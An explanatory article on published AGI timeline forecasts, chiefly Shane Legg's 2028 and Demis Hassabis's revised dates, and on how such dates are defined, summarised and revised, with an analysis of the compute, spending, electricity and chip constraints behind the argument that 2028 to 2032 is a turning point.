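# AI capability milestones dated 2028 and 2030 to 2032, and how such dates are set and revised

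## What a dated AI forecast says

A dated AI forecast gives a year by which AI will reach some level of capability. One forecast might be that software will be able to take over all of a company's programming by 2028, and another that it will be able to do any intellectual job by 2032. Company heads, independent researchers and panels of experts publish such dates. They most often forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though nearly everyone who uses the term defines it a little differently. The dates often fall in 2028 or between 2030 and 2032.

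| Who | Stated | Milestone | Date | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 | Forecast |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Oct 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 (earlier: about 2030) | Forecast |
| Benjamin Todd, writer on AI | Mar 2025 | AGI | "Significant chance" by 2030 | Forecast |
| METR, a group that measures AI capabilities | Mar 2025 | Software tasks that take a person a month, at 50% success | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Forecast from a trend |
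| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028, at less than even odds | Forecast |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | 2027 to early 2028 | Scenario |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Nov 2026 | AI that replaces human AI researchers | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | Conditional forecast |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
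| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Forecast |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Nov 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | 2030 (earlier: 2028 and 2032, for other milestones) | Forecast |
| LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, with a cost limit | Median 2050 | Forecast |

Two of these dates changed only this autumn. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI could be two or three years off, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Patel's move to 2030 is among the revisions collected in November in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Leaving the panel aside, much of the rough consensus among the dates is an illusion, because the people in the table are dating different things and making different kinds of statement about them.

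### Targets, forecasts and scenarios

OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target for when the company intends to have built something. A company may have good reasons to announce a target that its own engineers doubt it will meet, since an ambitious date attracts staff and money. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a useful one includes a probability. Shane Legg gives a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Events given a 50% chance should fail to happen about half the time, so an arrival in 2031 would not by itself prove Legg wrong.

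Scenarios are harder to place. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, treated them as conditional predictions: if certain conditions hold, certain outcomes follow. Their example was that human-level AI, if it is cheap to run and easy to copy, will cause mass unemployment. That prediction has no date in it at all. (They classed plans as conditional too: if someone carries out this plan, it will work. A company target is roughly a plan with a deadline.)

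*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, narrates a path from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It describes this path as "one of many possible futures", but the group also stated that its goal was predictive accuracy. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, group member Eli Lifland explained how both can be true. The group chose the answers it thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in many details that it considered individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would end up with.

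Any scenario this specific will be wrong somewhere. If ten independent details each have a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is less than 3%. One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against a scenario, but a miss on a main point, such as when AI starts to speed up AI research, is much stronger evidence.

### The milestone comes before the date

"AI by 2028" has no definite meaning until the speaker defines the milestone, as events in September 2026 showed. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then suggested that "we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

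Legg rejected both claims and kept his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of his interview with the *Financial Times*, compares the definitions. DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. OpenAI has defined it as one that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and Legg doubted that Astra met even that definition. Depending on who was judging, the same model in the same month either was already AGI or left a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

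Predictions that their makers intend to grade can have the same problem. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* that makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the previous ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed. The last of the nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that Benaich does not define AGI. Lee contrasts this with the LEAP panel, which counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050. Some of the 23-year gap must come from disagreement about the speed of progress, but nobody can tell how much until Benaich says what would count as AGI.

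AI milestones range from narrow to broad, and a narrow milestone covers one kind of work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines one such milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's broad milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) falls between the two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

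One of the main disagreements between forecasters is how far apart the narrow and broad dates should be. Mowshowitz expects a short gap, because a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI. Someone who thinks that progress needs scarce chips, slow experiments or experience of jobs outside software will expect a gap of years. A reader who hears only "2028" cannot tell whether the forecast is for the coder or the expert in everything.

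Even narrow definitions can be hard to check. No company will actually have to choose between its engineers and its AI tools, so outsiders must infer which it would choose from surveys and measurements. Still, a hypothetical choice is much easier to argue about than "powerful AI", the phrase Anthropic used in its forecast for early 2027. To judge that forecast, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to turn the phrase into a claim that events could prove false. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it should also have made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

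### One distribution, several dates

Once the milestone is fixed, a careful forecaster spreads her belief over many years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she writes down these made-up numbers:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 18% | 38% |
| 2029 | 13% | 51% |
| 2030 | 10% | 61% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 19% | 80% |
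| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the cumulative probability of arrival reaches 50%, falls near the end of 2029. Both accurately summarize the same forecast, and a headline can report either. The mode is more misleading on its own, because this forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will *not* arrive in 2027. Her forecast has no mean date because it includes some chance that the milestone never arrives. AI forecasts tend to be lopsided in this way because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be delayed by decades.

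The word "by" can make a forecast date ambiguous by a year. In this table, the probability for "by 2029" is 38% if the phrase means before 2029 begins and 51% if it means before 2029 ends.

Her 20th percentile, the date by which she sees a 20% chance of arrival, is the end of 2027, and her 80th is the end of 2035. Forecasters sometimes rank by speed instead, which reverses the percentiles. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called it "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning that he thought progress would probably be slower, with about a one-in-five chance of being at least that fast. Ranked by arrival date, the scenario is at the 20th percentile.

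Newspaper coverage has confused modes with medians. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors' modal year was 2027, but lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Washington Post* compared the old mode with the new median. If a bare year is treated as its midpoint, as the group does, the median moved back by about two and a half years. Starting from the mode adds another year that doesn't reflect any change of mind.

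### What the date assumes

Many forecasts are conditional, but people often leave out the condition when they repeat the date. The most common condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if development runs at full speed, but only 10% if governments or companies slow it, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Accounting for a possible slowdown therefore moves the forecaster's median date from before the end of 2028 to after it.

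Even specialists have been unclear about whether their dates allow for slowdowns. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supplementary material had implied such an allowance while some of them were assuming none. Since August 2026 they have forecast what happens if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. If a slowdown does come, a milestone that arrives later than forecast won't show whether they were right. They are hoping for a slowdown, as the November update in which Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward also called for a pause.

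A date for the technology's existence is also different from a date for its widespread use. Mowshowitz lists several things that people conflate under the word "timelines", including the time until a system with given capabilities exists and the time until it has some impact in the physical world. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 but most of the economy is not automated until around 2029. Someone who expects hospitals and ministries to adopt AI at their usual pace could accept the date for superintelligence and still expect widespread automation decades later.

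Some definitions depend partly on whether a system is practical to use. Under LEAP's cost limit, a system that could do all the work at fifty times the human price would not count as AGI. The Automated Coder milestone, by contrast, concerns what a leading AI company has internally, and the company might have such a system for months before the public can buy it.

### When new evidence should move a date

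A new model should change a forecast only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster expected. AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a forecaster expects this to double every six months. If the best model six months from now has twice the time horizon of today's best, her date should stay roughly the same, however impressive the model is to use.

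Her confidence may change even if her median date does not. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to a fast trend that reaches the milestone in 2027, 50% to a middle trend that reaches it in 2029, and 25% to a slow trend that reaches it in 2035. A new model's result then falls exactly on the middle trend. Real models scatter around any trend, so say this result had a 60% chance if the middle trend is right and a 20% chance under either of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result, then rescales the products to total 100%. The fast and slow trends fall to 12.5% each and the middle one rises to 75%, so her median is still 2029, but she is much more confident in it.

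Suppose the model does much better than expected, which has a 60% chance under the fast trend, 20% under the middle one and 5% under the slow one. The same arithmetic then gives the fast trend a probability of 57%, and her median jumps to 2027.

The AI Futures Project made both kinds of revision within three months. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had barely moved and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The group calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even in its most aggressive forecast, it had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues moved their date for the SAR forward into 2027.

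Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought forecasters were partly responsible for their own surprise. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and many of the revisions looked to him like "people fixing their failure to update previously". His caution seems to apply generally, since the size of a revision depends as much on what the forecaster had expected as on the news.

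Writing expectations down is useful for the same reason. In March 2025, Todd wrote down figures for what a continued trend would imply by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) revisited them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that progress had been faster than they implied. Greenblatt could state his error even more exactly. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's own tasks, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he put the figure at around 20.

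Forecast dates also move later when time passes without the milestone, even if no other evidence arrives. In the made-up table, if 2027 ends without the milestone, the forecaster drops the 20% she had put on that year and scales the remaining 80% up to 100%. The chance of arrival is now about 39% by the end of 2029 and about 51% by the end of 2030, so the median moves from 2029 to 2030. A newspaper could report that she had pushed her date back, although she has not changed the relative odds she gives the later years.

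A forecaster at the AI Futures Project told a reader that he or she thought each year of data should, on average, narrow a forecast's range of dates. But if the evidence points to later dates, the range may well widen, because the probability spreads over more years, including years when computing power and research staff grow more slowly.

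## Google DeepMind: Shane Legg's 2028 and Demis Hassabis's 2030

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has given roughly the same date for human-level AI since before the company existed. Hassabis used to give later and vaguer dates, but he moved them earlier during 2026 and may now expect AGI sooner than Legg does.

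### Legg's forecast since 1999

In December 2009, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His estimate now had a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic. The mean was later than the mode because of the probability he gave to the 2030s.

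At the end of 2011, Legg left his forecast unchanged, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He described it as log-normal, meaning that the probability rises fairly quickly to a peak and then declines slowly over the later years.

| Stated | Milestone | Legg's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
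| 2011, in an interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |

The year 2028 appears in five of the six rows, as Legg's mean in 2009 and as his median since the 2011 interview. The spread also changed, because in 2009 he left only 10% for all the years outside 2018 to 2036, while in the interview he gave 10% to the years after 2050 alone. By October 2023, when he explained his date on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, 2028 had become the headline figure.

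By keeping the date fixed for so long, Legg has in effect revised his forecast, because a median should move later as years pass without the milestone. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010 and has Legg's mode and mean puts about half of its probability before 2027. Excluding the years that have already passed moves the median to around 2031 and leaves only about a one-in-four chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Legg still gives 50%, so either he now expects faster progress than he did in 2009 or he is dating an easier milestone.

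### From computing power to a year

Legg has credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with shaping his view. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He then projected from the historical growth in computing power per dollar that a $1,000 computer would reach that figure by about 2020. He expected the software to take longer, with much of it coming from reverse-engineering the brain, and settled on 2029 for a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

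His 2029 date therefore depends on at least three assumptions: that computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially, that counting connections captures what matters about a brain, and that scientists can work out how the brain works within about a decade of having the hardware. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on the date, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate.

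In 2009, Legg made his own calculation using the speeds of the fastest supercomputers of the previous 50 years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test of arithmetic speed. He extended the trend to about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

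He then estimated how long the algorithms would take. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and that AI designers could borrow from it. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was "the really tough nut to crack", and Legg expected neuroscience to help little with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce something powerful enough to do the cortex's job within ten years, so by about 2019. A mode of 2025 leaves roughly six more years to turn the parts into a working system. Legg based both the ten years and the six on his own judgment rather than on a trend line.

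### How the extrapolation held up

Legg's hardware forecast was about two years too early. The first machine in the Top500 ranking to pass 10^18 operations per second on the LINPACK benchmark was listed in 2022. Kurzweil's forecast was further off. In 2019 a graphics card costing around $1,000 could perform at most about 10^14 low-precision operations per second, roughly 1/200 of his figure for the brain. AI advanced quickly anyway, in large part because companies spent billions of dollars on computers rather than waiting for a $1,000 machine to become powerful enough.

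Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain were always uncertain. In 2005 Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second for matching what the brain does and 10^19 for simulating one person's brain in detail. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, but gave up to a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold error in the estimate moves the date by 20 years. These figures also cover only the computation needed to *run* something like a brain, and training one may take far more or far less than running it for the length of a human childhood.

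Legg's guess about algorithms has held up better, though mostly not for the reasons he gave. By 2019 researchers had powerful general-purpose models that learned from raw data. But today's language models don't use the techniques he had listed as candidates, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, and they owe more to predicting huge amounts of text than to studies of the cortex. His record fits fairly well with an argument made by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that it is easier to forecast how much computation a given sum will buy than which computing architecture will provide it.

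At the end of 2011, Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years: a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had built rudimentary versions of the separate abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one system. The usual candidate for Legg's proto-AGI is DeepMind's Gato, which came out in 2022 and could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. If it counts, his forecast was between two and three years too early. That is a fairly small error over eight years, but an equal delay to AGI would be enough to move his date from 2028 to 2031.

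The bigger weakness of the method is that a curve of operations per second can't be used to predict which abilities will arrive first, such as whether a machine might prove a famous theorem before it can reliably do things that most people find easy. Over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Legg had described current systems as fragile at visual understanding and at continual learning, meaning the ability to keep learning after training ends, according to the summary of Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025).

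### Minimal AGI and full AGI

In that podcast Legg also distinguished minimal AGI, which only has to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder reported that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

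Legg proposed a demanding test for minimal AGI. A system would first have to pass a broad set of tests of ordinary human cognition. A team with full access to it would then spend months looking for a typical cognitive task that it fails, and the system would qualify if they found none. Under this rule, a single persistent weakness, perhaps in reading diagrams or remembering last week's work, could keep a system from qualifying for years even if it could do original mathematics.

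AI progress in 2026 has not followed the order that the terms "minimal AGI" and "full AGI" suggest, with ordinary tasks mastered before exceptional ones. The last ordinary weaknesses may disappear only after most of the exceptional abilities are in place, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the gap between minimal and full AGI to be much shorter than three years.

### Hassabis moves from 2030 to 2028 or 2029

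For a long time, Hassabis said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on his change of mind. Repeating a range like that every year pushes the date back by a year each time. He has also named a calendar year, saying in June 2025 that AGI would help people to "colonize the galaxy" beginning in 2030, as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. A year later he was still saying around 2030, give or take a year, in remarks quoted in InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026).

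澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) tracks how Hassabis's forecast changed during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. The early end of his range therefore moved from mid-2029 to late 2028, and the late end from mid-2031 to late 2029. He attached no probability to any of these ranges, so it is unclear whether the October range is his median, his best guess or the period in which he is nearly certain AGI will arrive.

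澎湃新闻 links the revision partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Isomorphic reported in February that its system was more than twice as accurate as DeepMind's earlier model, AlphaFold 3, at predicting the hardest cases of proteins binding to drug-like molecules. This result alone is weak evidence for an AGI date, because the system is specialized and the company was still planning its first human trial.

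Hassabis uses DeepMind's definition of AGI, which is stricter than Legg's minimal AGI because it requires *all* human cognitive abilities. He thinks current models still lack consistent thinking and original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). In other interviews he has also listed continual learning and long-term planning. Kanchwala's account of the October interview, *'It's Soon'*, loosens the definition to human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", which a system could have while still failing at many things.

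In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test of originality that he calls the Einstein test. An AI would be trained only on what people knew before 1901, then tested on whether it could come up unprompted with the ideas Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The test would be hard to run, since far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models train on, and any later physics in the data would spoil the result. It sets a high bar because Einstein had to find the question as well as answer it. The November proofs, though impressive, mostly settled questions that mathematicians had already posed, and VentureBeat noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

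Until this autumn, different definitions could explain most of the gap between the two men's dates. Legg gave 2028 for the easier milestone, and Hassabis gave about 2030 for one close to Legg's full AGI. Definitions no longer explain the gap, because Hassabis now puts the harder milestone in 2028 or 2029, at least two years before the period that Legg's figures imply. Legg may have shortened his estimate of three to six years between the milestones since he gave it in December 2025. If he hasn't, the two founders now disagree about the speed of progress, and Hassabis is the more optimistic.

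### Skill, luck or a loose definition

Legg's 2028 looks far more plausible now than it did in 2009, and he deserves some credit for that, since few experts agreed with him then. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, which collects early surveys, lists a 2006 poll in which 82% of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years or never arrive. Even attendees at a 2009 conference devoted to AGI put a 50% chance on it arriving by 2040. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes Legg presenting his ideas on machine superintelligence to 50 people in London that Halloween. Most AGI researchers he knew kept the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. Legg disagreed with the majority because he expected more computing power to make learning algorithms work, and he was broadly right.

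Luck could still explain much of why Legg's year looks good. Stuart Armstrong's analysis of past predictions, summarized in *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), found that many put AI 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts showed little sign of doing better than anyone else. Legg's 2009 dates were 16 to 19 years away. With enough people making such predictions, someone was bound to pick a date that looked good in 2026. Others did worse, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a prominent writer on AI risk, who in 2001 gave a date of about 2010.

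The best reply is that Legg has kept the same date, while the usual prediction keeps moving later. His date was 26 years away in 1999 and is two years away today, and he built a company on the idea in the meantime. But keeping the same date doesn't show that his confidence was well calibrated. When Legg published his 90% range, the researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such confidence required explaining why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted that this sample was probably biased. On that evidence, his 18-year range should have been wider, and the much later 90% date he gave in the 2011 interview suggests that he may have come to think so too.

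"Human-level" may have been vague enough to fit any outcome. Legg himself called it "a rather vague term" in 2011, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. His narrower term, minimal AGI, could look like a way to protect his predicted date. But when Brockman and Huang declared AGI in September 2026, Legg could have accepted their looser standards and claimed that his forecast had come true early, and he did not. For now, he denies that AGI has arrived, although he predicted in 2009 that skeptics would deny it when it came.

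## The argument that 2028 to 2032 is a turning point for investment in AI

Legg projected the growth of computing power to find the year in which it would be high enough. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, focused on when that growth would slow. In March 2025 he argued that AI companies could keep multiplying their computing power and research staff at the current pace until about 2028. Sometime between 2028 and 2032, they would start to run short of money, electricity, chips and people. Progress would then slow unless AI could already do much of the research itself. By this argument, AGI is unusually likely to arrive before about 2030 and much less likely in any one year after that.

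In 2025, Todd used "AGI" loosely to mean AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. His October 2026 update, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours), defines it as AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. His argument depends more on AI reaching a lower milestone, where it contributes enough to AI research to make up for the slowdown in everything else.

### The four drivers

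Todd divided recent progress into four drivers. One is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The computation used for pretraining was growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Combined, these trends increased effective compute, which counts more efficient methods as extra computation, twelvefold a year. In 2019, GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and in 2023, GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Todd estimated a 300,000-fold gap in effective compute between the two models, close to the 250,000-fold increase that five years of twelvefold growth would produce. He expected another jump of that size by around 2028.

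The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, and developers adjust it to reason more in the ways that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, trained this way and released in 2024, answered about 70% of a set of PhD-level science questions on which GPT-4 had done little better than guess. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computation for this stage of its model R1, so a company that spent $1 billion could use 1,000 times as much.

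A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose steadily as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than usual. A customer with an important enough problem can therefore pay for performance that would otherwise come later. Todd guessed that paying 100,000 times more per question would bring that performance forward by about two years.

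The last driver is agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which it plans, acts and checks the result. Todd was least sure about this driver, but he thought small gains in reliability could make a large difference. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, compared with 82% for an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time.

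All four drivers depend on computing power and researchers, so a shortage of either would slow them all. New drivers have also appeared every year or two, and Todd thinks this is because a growing number of people, with more and more chips, have been looking for them.

The drivers have all kept working so far, but one source of growth is nearly used up. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning grew from a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 to more than half now. Companies could expand it very quickly by shifting computation from elsewhere, but it can now grow only about as fast as total training computation.

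### Money

If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, a run will cost $3 billion after one year, $9 billion after two, $27 billion after three, $81 billion after four and $6.6 trillion after eight. The growth rate is constant, but the first tripling adds $2 billion and the fourth adds $54 billion.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2024, gives a slower growth rate for spending on training runs, about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same run still reaches $81 billion, with a delay of less than a year.

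The hardware costs even more, because a company has to build the whole cluster of chips before using it for a few months of training. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a $6 billion run that needs a $60 billion cluster. By that ratio, an $81 billion run needs about $800 billion of hardware. For comparison, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet each made between $60 billion and $100 billion in profit in 2024.

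Todd expected a $10 billion training run by 2028, which any of these companies could afford. The next tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, on the scale of the Apollo program. The one after that would take trillions, and he thought AI that earned enough to pay for it would probably already be AGI.

Spending has since risen very fast. In an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put AI capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. The total by the end of the decade would be over $10 trillion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computation in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

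But if spending only doubles between 2026 and 2028, it grows by about 40% a year, far less than threefold. According to Epoch's 2024 study, the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, which is also about 40% a year. Together, these rates would make new computing power double each year, which is already slower than today's growth. The leading companies can grow faster than that average for a while by taking a larger share. About a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Patel expects them to control most of the world's usable supply within a few years. Their share can't keep growing for long either, because it can't exceed 100%.

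In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (*AI data centers*). After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings. Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson nevertheless concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing was unlikely to stop growth in the near future.

Growth could slow before investors run out of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will fund one expansion at a time, waiting to see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each expansion will take longer than the last.

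### Electricity, chips and researchers

Epoch's August 2024 study was the most detailed work on the physical limits when Todd wrote his article. It estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030, whatever the price. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
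| Electricity across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. Fourfold yearly growth would lead to a run of that size by the same year, so Epoch gave no physical reason to expect a slowdown before then. It expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

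The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Reaching the 2030 figure would take a 400-fold increase, or a little over four years of fourfold annual growth. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the schedule still looks possible.

Electricity has been less of a problem than the study suggested. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record power capacity for a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest in mid-2026 had about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same rate, a site would pass 5 gigawatts, the top of Epoch's 2030 range for one location, during 2028.

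The national electricity supply is a harder limit. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need 40%. Power stations take time to build, and regulators can block them. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies can afford two or three times the normal price.

Chips now look like the tightest limit. In 2024, Epoch thought the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had plenty of advanced capacity. Nvidia's main AI chip needed only about 5% of one production line, and the shortages were in packaging and memory. By October 2026, AI chips took up around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Production for AI can double once more by displacing phone chips, but after that TSMC has to build new factories. These factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML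 makes the most advanced ones.

Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which 80,000 Hours rounds to 50%. It has recently grown three- to fivefold a year. The 50% estimate is pessimistic, because TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on new plant and equipment in the last five years, and an industry earning trillions from AI could pay for much more.

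Growth in chip supply has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in the total stock of computing power has slowed too. It was about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate at the start of 2026, and 2.6-fold in the most recent year.

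The largest data centers have grown faster than the industry total. From August 2024 to June 2026, the record for computing power in one data center doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year, according to Epoch AI. A company that wants one very large training run can therefore stay on the old trend longer than the industry as a whole.

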